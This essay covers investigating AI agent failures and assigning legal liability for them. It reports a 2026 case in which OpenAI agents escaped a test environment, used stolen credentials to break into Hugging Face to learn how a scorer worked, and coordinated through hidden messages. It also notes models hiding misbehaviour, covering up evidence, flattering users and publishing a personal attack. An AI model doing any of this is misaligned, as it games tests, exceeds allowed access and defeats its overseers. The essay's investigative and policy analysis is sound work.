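A better test would be for a developer to keep an exact copy of this year's environment and have each new model try to escape from both the copy and the current version. New models will probably escape from the old copy eventually. The first reading will look right if, over several generations, models rarely escape from the current version and most of the remaining escapes happen because somebody failed to follow a known rule. The second will look right if each generation escapes from an up-to-date environment whose operators followed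 every rule, particularly if monitors also take longer to detect the escapes.

Outsiders can't yet compile such a record. No law required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in, according to Booth. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports on a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI has since agreed to give four independent organisations access to its models and monitoring systems. One of them, METR, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. To help outsiders compile the record, METR's report would need to give the number of runs as well as the number of escapes.

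## Tracing a failure to the system and the cause

Investigators can explain a failure that nobody foresaw if someone has kept the evidence. Suppose a supplier's invoice vanishes from the company's shared mailbox. The company wants to know whether its own agent, another firm's agent or a person deleted it. It also wants to find the step that went wrong, such as the agent mistaking the invoice for an advertisement. To prevent a repeat, it has to know why the agent made that mistake, which may be because of its training, instructions or tools. The reason has proved the hardest of these to establish, as with Yue's emptied inbox.

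### Records, identifiers and replay

Developers can keep an agent from altering its own log by putting a separate program between the agent and everything it communicates with, and having that program copy each exchange to a computer the agent can't reach. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program in this position to record three existing agent systems without altering the agents. The research organisation METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect their recording tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

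The log must also record which agent took each action. If ten agents share one password for the mail server, the server's log can show that one of them deleted a message, but not which one. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, many of the company's research jobs shared a credential for the internal service through which its agents later escaped. The company stopped giving that credential to new jobs in early July.

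Giving every run its own number and password solves this problem inside a company. Outside the company, it works only while the agent uses its own identity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used Hugging Face users' login details, which they had found on the internet, so Hugging Face would not have seen an identifier issued by OpenAI.

With a good log, an investigator can also replay the agent's run from a chosen step, but the replay may not be exact. A website may have changed, or the developer may have withdrawn the model. Even tiny rounding differences between computers can change one word of the agent's output, and the replay then diverges from the original run.

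Without an exact replay, the investigator has to work with probabilities. Suppose the agent misread the invoice at step 12 and the task then failed. The investigator reruns the rest of the task 100 times with the misreading left in, and it fails 60 times. With the misreading corrected, it fails 10 times in 100. Some of the 60 failures might have happened anyway, but the misreading made the difference in at least

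(0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6 ≈ 83 per cent

of them. So step 12 is probably to blame for the lost invoice, but the investigator can't be certain. A single successful rerun after the correction would have been weak evidence, because the agent succeeds 40 times in 100 even with the mistake.

### Finding the faulty step

Mistakes are harder to find when several agents share a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems into a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts looked for the earliest step in each failure that, if corrected, would have led to success. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

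The researchers then gave the logs to language models. The best method named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. On the logs of one complex, hand-designed system, even the best result for naming the right step was below 9 per cent.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models found the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of the short logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25 to 39 per cent of the long ones, which average 29. The percentages for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test apparently used only 28 of them, and the best model got only four more right than the worst.

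Models may also be capable of more than their answers show. When asked, the small model Qwen 7B found the step in at most 14 per cent of the short logs. A simple statistical classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the model's internal numbers found it in 48 per cent.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score on the whole benchmark. Its method named the right agent 72 per cent of the time and the right step 53 per cent. It first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one case, an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method traced the total back to the table and correctly identified step 16 as the error.

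Scores are higher still on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted a known error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so nobody had to judge the cause afterwards. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues found the right step up to 80 per cent of the time. But the same model scored 70 per cent when it was just shown the whole log, compared with 18 per cent on the original benchmark, so inserted errors are evidently much easier to spot than natural ones.

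More complete records also make failures easier to trace. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that this makes at least 21 per cent of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records. A model identified the step that caused the failure in 30 per cent of these, but in only 17 per cent without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the model rerun parts of the task raised its score to 33 per cent.

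Identifying the faulty step is difficult partly because the answer depends on which rule is used. Suppose one agent labels an invoice as an advertisement, and a second agent that checks labels approves it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the first agent is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have led to the right label. Chen and colleagues' rule makes the checker responsible, because the system could still have recovered until the checker approved the wrong label. Nobody can determine from a log which rule is right. A company repairing the system would probably look at both agents.

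### What to record about an agent

After finding the step where an agent failed, investigators still need to explain why it failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the idea from accident investigation that an incident has a chain of causes. Some are in the system, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Others are in the context, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. The last cause is usually a "cognitive error", in which the agent misreads something, decides badly or carries out its decision wrongly. For example, an agent might email a customer's details to a stranger because a web page contained a hidden instruction to send them and the surrounding software failed to filter it out.

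To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that use agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and to give investigators access to the system itself. Useful logs include the model's written reasoning and its browser history. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack these, because companies contribute voluntarily and the material can be sensitive.

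Like a cockpit voice recording, a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached a decision. It can also become less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide their bad behaviour.

Even the developer may be unable to identify the cause of a failure that arises in training. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI could say only that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. By contrast, when xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations in May 2025, the company traced this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions.

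How long to keep records depends on how long a failure can go unnoticed. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip that one of its models had sent to Philadelphia police. It had the evidence throughout, but nobody had looked for it. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, it probably couldn't have traced the tip. The police would have had little reason to try, because their system had marked it as spam.

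### Identifying Hugging Face's intruder

Hugging Face cut off the July intrusion on the 13th and reported it publicly on the 16th. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, using AI to do in hours what would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers.

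From its logs, Hugging Face could tell what the intruder had done and that it was an automated system of agents. It could not tell which language model the agents were using. The answer came from OpenAI, whose technical report gives this sequence:

- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. Nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face.
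- On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also come across the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's agents were identified as the ones involved four days after Hugging Face's announcement. That is fairly quick, but it depended on the agents leaving files behind and on OpenAI coming forward. Booth reports that laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An operator that discovered a smaller break-in by its own agents could have kept quiet, and the victim might never have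 learned whose agents were responsible.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then tried to find out why the agents had done it. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

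The three investigators could not read all this in six days. They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it made errors they did not catch for some time. Some of the records were also incomplete or unreliable. The investigators could not run the other model, an unreleased one that OpenAI had shut down after the incident. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that this model powered 95 per cent of the agents.

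The investigators' understanding changed a good deal as they received more data. At first they thought the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

Published accounts differ on which dates the investigators were allowed to examine. METR's report gives 26 June to 13 July, and so do Jackson and Ford. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), gives 7 to 13 July. The longer period seems to be the official one. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which probably explains the discrepancy. Both periods exclude the messages agents began leaving for each other in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network that continued after 13 July.

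The investigation was also limited to seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. It did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get credit for their tasks, but the difference matters for redesigning the test, because hiding the answers more securely would not stop agents that were studying the scorer.

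According to OpenAI's report, the main model trained during a period when agents had an unintended message board and unintended internet access, so training may have rewarded it for using both. One could test this by training a copy without those episodes and checking whether it behaved the same way, but the investigators did not have the model or the time.

Without such tests, people can easily misread a model's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't establish that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. When researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. The post calls for "model forensics", follow-up research into why a model acted as it did.

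### How air accident investigators work

Air accident investigators have better evidence and more power. An airliner's flight data recorder sits in an armoured case and keeps at least the last 25 hours of data. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of both manufacturers and the aviation regulator, and it can subpoena documents and witnesses.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, air accident investigators also work to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law keeps the safety board's report out of lawsuits for damages, although the people suing can use the underlying facts. These rules give pilots and engineers less reason to stay silent, which Dobbe saw as a danger of blame. Aviation also has a standard way of looking beyond the final mistake. As Ezell and colleagues describe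 it, investigators trace an unsafe act to the conditions that led to it, then to supervision, and then to the organisation.

The investigators at OpenAI had no such legal footing. OpenAI had invited them and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of the wording. Jackson and Ford object that the company responsible for the incident chose the investigators and what they saw.

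AI investigators can run a model thousands of times in the situation that led to a failure, if they have access to the model, whereas air accident investigators cannot put the same crew through the same flight again. But AI investigators have less time, because a developer may replace a model within months. An investigation that takes a year may explain the behaviour of a system that nobody uses any more, though its findings about training could still apply to the next model.

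### Proposals for AI investigations

METR had proposed something much more thorough on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four developers in a report published in May. What its staff received at OpenAI fell well short of the proposal:

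| METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| weeks or months for a full investigation | six days |
| ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| complete transcripts | a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| interviews with staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| a search of the training data for similar behaviour | training outside the agreed scope |

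American legislators have proposed giving investigators legal powers. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. ExecutiveGov reports that it would create a five-member board that could issue subpoenas but not regulate. The board would have to publish its findings and would accept anonymous reports of near misses. In November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on a bipartisan bill. Both were still proposals when these reports appeared.

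Markey's board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, particularly those affecting critical infrastructure. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might qualify, but a false tip to the police or an agent that empties a company's mailbox probably would not. The board could subpoena a developer's logs and training records. To find out why a model behaved as it did, the board would also need the power to make the developer preserve the model and let investigators run it.

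## Deciding who answers for unpredictable behaviour

Suppose the mailbox agent sends a supplier's confidential prices to a rival, and the supplier loses a £200,000 contract. Even if investigators trace the leak to the agent, the supplier still has to show that someone is liable. The usual claim is negligence, which makes people pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Courts ask, among other things, whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the harm. If nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, nobody seems to have been careless, and the supplier bears the loss.

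### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name in 2004. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. A machine's manual normally settles who had control. If the machine does what the manual describes, the operator answers for the result. If it doesn't, the manufacturer does.
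3. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that no manual could have described. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works and not flaws in its construction.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has more information than its operator.
5. Society will not give up such machines.

Some harm will therefore occur for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong.

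Matthias concedes in a footnote that such lifts are statistically predictable, but dismisses this because a good average does not guarantee against errors. That is true, but compensating victims does not require a guarantee. If one lift in 1,000 causes a £5,000 loss each year, the manufacturer can cover all the claims by adding £5 to every lift's annual service charge.

Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument. The first premise is plausible for blame but much less so for compensation. Employers, for example, routinely pay for harm their employees do at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. The gap may therefore be real for blame, but the law can still close it for compensation. Matthias later saw the obstacle as partly political, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

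*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) makes a similar case about American law. Bathaee argues that if even the creator of an opaque system can't foresee its decisions, neither can the hypothetical reasonable person whom courts use as a standard. Opacity also makes it harder to prove what caused a loss. Investors who sue a company for lying about its research must normally show that they relied on the lie. If an opaque AI chose the shares, they may be unable to show that the lie made any difference, especially if they kept no copy of the AI as it was when it made the choice.

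Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Where AI only helps a person decide, the existing tests mostly still work. Where it acts alone, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits people had placed on it and how closely they watched it. The company with the mailbox would probably be liable if it had let the agent write to anyone and then ignored the log for a month. This is a standard of reasonable care for unpredictable systems, so unpredictability seems less of an obstacle to proving negligence than Bathaee's first argument suggests.

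### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Courts don't usually require anyone to foresee exactly how harm will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the boy even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child.

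By the same reasoning, a company that lets an agent read confidential mail and write to strangers can foresee a leak, even if it cannot foresee the particular email. Its supplier may also have warned it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Chinese developer Moonshot, in the release notes for its Kimi K3 model, warns of unexpected decisions the model may make in ambiguous situations and advises users to set explicit limits. Matthias thought a manual transferred responsibility to the operator because it explained what the machine would do. A warning like Moonshot's does not let the customer control the model by predicting what it will do, so it is a weaker reason for releasing the developer from responsibility, although it makes it harder for the customer to claim surprise.

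In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, the legal scholar Daria Kim (2023) argues that calling AI "unpredictable" misleads people assessing whether liability law is adequate. She sees the main difficulty as the number of people whose conduct contributes to a harm. In the supplier's case, the model's developer, the firm that built the agent, the company and the employee who wrote the instruction may each have contributed a little. Tracing the harm to so many contributors is probably a bigger practical problem for the supplier than foreseeability.

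A developer that foresees a harm isn't necessarily liable for it. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* describes an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales, in which an autonomous robot injures a child despite extensive precautions. The developer may have known that this could happen, but it was not negligent if it took all reasonable care. The Commission points out that the law already leaves some losses with the people who suffer them, and that a gap in liability justifies reform only if it is unacceptable given what liability is for. The gap may well be unacceptable for agents that millions of people use, because firms would keep the profits from running them while strangers bore the losses.

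### Blame on the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people sometimes find someone to blame too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for such a failure despite having had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the human operator protects the technology and the firm behind it by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

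In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. The driver was at fault, but people are bad at watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, and Uber had made that the driver's job.

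Gujral (2026), in *The AI Instinct*, warns that companies may deliberately design systems so that blame falls on individuals. An employee who has to approve 1,200 deletions a day will soon approve them out of habit, but will officially have authorised every one. Amer and colleagues argue that people held accountable for a system need the information, time and authority to challenge its results or suspend its use, and that an approval step alone is not responsible oversight.

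### Paying without fault

Strict liability avoids much of this. American courts commonly apply it to blasting with explosives. If a blast cracks a neighbour's wall, the neighbour has to prove that the blast caused the crack, but not that the contractor was careless.

Bathaee opposes strict liability for AI on the grounds that it works only if developers can anticipate harm well enough to prevent it or insure against it. But a firm can respond to the average harm its AI causes without being able to predict each incident. Suppose an agent earns its owner £100,000 a year and causes other people an average of £150,000 of harm a year, which no reasonable precaution would prevent. An owner liable only for negligence would pay nothing and keep running the agent. Strict liability would leave the owner losing an average of £50,000 a year, which is a reason to stop running the agent or restrict it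 to safer work.

Bathaee's objection is stronger where nobody has enough experience to calculate an average. Some insurers seem to lack that experience. Since January 2026, standard policy wordings from the data firm Verisk have let American insurers exclude generative AI from businesses' general liability cover.

A legislature also has to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain that borrows from medieval English law on animals. They classify an AI system by how dangerous it is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, a low risk with a clear owner who must compensate anyone it harms. A system that prioritises emergency patients is more like a pit bull, which also has an owner but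 needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is like a fox, which belongs to nobody. People harmed by such a model have no one to sue unless the law treats whoever runs a copy as its owner.

Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that there will be money to compensate victims. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to find out whether a sensor, the software or a map failed.

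### How nuclear liability works

Nuclear law goes further by directing claims to one party. International conventions make a plant's operator liable for an accident without proof of fault, and generally protect its suppliers from claims. Victims know whom to sue, and each supplier does not have to insure against damage across a whole region.

The United States has its own system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 until the end of 2065. A supplier can still be legally liable, but the operator's cover pays on its behalf. The money comes in layers:

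1. The operator of a large plant buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year.
3. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress undertakes to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

With about 95 reactors, the first two layers provide

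$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion ≈ $15.5 billion,

and a 5 per cent surcharge on the second layer can raise this to about $16.3 billion. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the first layer. The second layer has never paid out, but it gives every operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

A similar pool for AI would have fewer members. Five developers promising $3 billion each could match the nuclear total, but if one failed, the fund would lose a fifth of its money. It is also less obvious who should be liable first. The company that runs an agent controls its permissions but may be too small to pay. The developer can afford more, but may not know how each customer has set up its agent. Making the company and its insurer pay first, with a right to recover from the developer, would at least spare the victim from working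 out how much each owes.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to defective AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, apart from free and open-source software that people supply outside any commercial activity. Several of its rules help people harmed by systems they can't understand:

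- Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning.
- A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer withholds it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

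However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defence, but where it survives, liability again depends on foresight for the kind of failure that worried Matthias. The Directive also compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property or loss of data, and not for purely professional losses, so it would not compensate the supplier that lost its contract or Hugging Face.

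A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people and businesses bring claims based on fault. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses therefore still depend mainly on their contracts and each country's negligence law.

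A Canadian small-claims tribunal has rejected the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own output. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer, that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, was wrong. When Moffatt sued, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

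The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal did not ask whether anyone could have predicted that particular answer. Its decisions don't bind other courts, and wrong advice about a refund is an ordinary harm, but the same reasoning would also apply to a company whose AI agent misquotes a price.

California has put a similar principle into statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's excuse, but defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which is the problem Bathaee identified.

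American courts have begun to consider whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. A mother had brought the case after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the point. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in concerns agents, which raise harder questions. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* argues that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, but that doing so becomes harder when delegation turns into loss of control.

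### The dispute over "rogue" models

Whether a harm looks foreseeable depends partly on how people describe it. Saying that a model "went rogue" makes the harm sound unforeseeable, while saying that staff left a connection open makes it sound like negligence. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that "went rogue" is unhelpful because it shifts responsibility away from human failures. They credit the point to critics whom NPR and Fortune quoted within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) similarly accuses the industry of blaming its models for operating within limits that its own staff set.

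Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes an agent that published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming library. The person behind the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight. The article calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering". But that person had chosen to let the agent publish and had chosen how closely to supervise it, and a court could judge both choices without deciding what the agent intended.

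*The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026), published in a Royal Society journal in November, gives the objection a theoretical basis. It lists six capacities that anything must have before it can answer for its actions, including having needs of its own, governing itself by norms it can revise, and recognising its actions as its own. Verschure argues that the agents in the incidents of mid-2026 lacked at least these three, so anyone who attributes such an incident to the machine must first rule out human failure to avoid making the machine a scapegoat. A companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, adds that a system's designer remains accountable if outsiders can't audit the system for these capacities.

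The researcher Frank Martela disagrees. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he argues that some AI agents already meet three philosophical conditions for free will (agency, choice and control) and that moral responsibility may be shifting from developers to the AI itself.

Some of Verschure's evidence is open to question. Verschure cites tests in which models became far less harmful once a scenario was clearly real, which suggests that they were following the framing people had given them. But in the UK institute's replay, Mythos 5 kept attacking despite repeated evidence that its target was real. The replay shows that correcting the humans' framing would not always have prevented the harm, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 is responsible.

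Neither theory settles who should pay, and Verschure explicitly offers no account of legal liability. A dog has needs of its own, which Verschure says current AI lacks, yet the dog's owner may have to pay when it bites someone. Responsibility in the Hugging Face case can also be assessed without a theory of machine agency. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the internet without permission weeks earlier, which is good evidence that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Engineers still have reason to study the model's part in the incident, since some models attack far more often than others in the same environment.

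### Harm that no firm can pay for

Japanese law made TEPCO liable for the Fukushima accident without proof of fault and with no upper limit. But it required the company to hold only ¥120 billion in financial cover for the site, and compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. TEPCO could keep paying only because a state-backed fund advanced most of the money.

A firm that couldn't pay for all the harm it caused also has less reason to take precautions. Suppose a firm worth £10 billion runs a project with a 1 per cent chance of causing £1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is £10 billion, but the firm expects to pay only 1 per cent of its own worth, or £100 million. A precaution costing £1 billion that halved the risk would save other people £5 billion on average but the firm only £50 million, so liability alone gives the firm no reason to pay for it. Compulsory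 insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

Unlikely disasters are hard to deter even when the firm could pay for the damage. If the risk is one in 1,000 each year, a manager who expects to stay three more years has a 99.7 per cent chance of leaving before a disaster happens, and the manager's bonus may depend on releasing the product this quarter.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI does modest harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Suppose one in 10,000 incidents of some kind would cause £1 trillion of harm, of which the firm could pay only £10 billion. Spreading the remaining £990 billion over 10,000 incidents adds £99 million to the damages for each. This would make the firm take the risk of catastrophe into account while it could still pay.

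The figure of one in 10,000 is hard to establish. If the true figure were one in a million, the right addition would be just under £1 million, but no court has the data to tell which figure is correct for a catastrophe that has never happened. Large awards would also give firms a strong reason to hide near misses, which investigators need to hear about. A government could instead require firms to get a licence before running the most dangerous systems, which would not depend on their ability to pay afterwards. But the licensing authority would have to judge in advance whether each system was safe enough.
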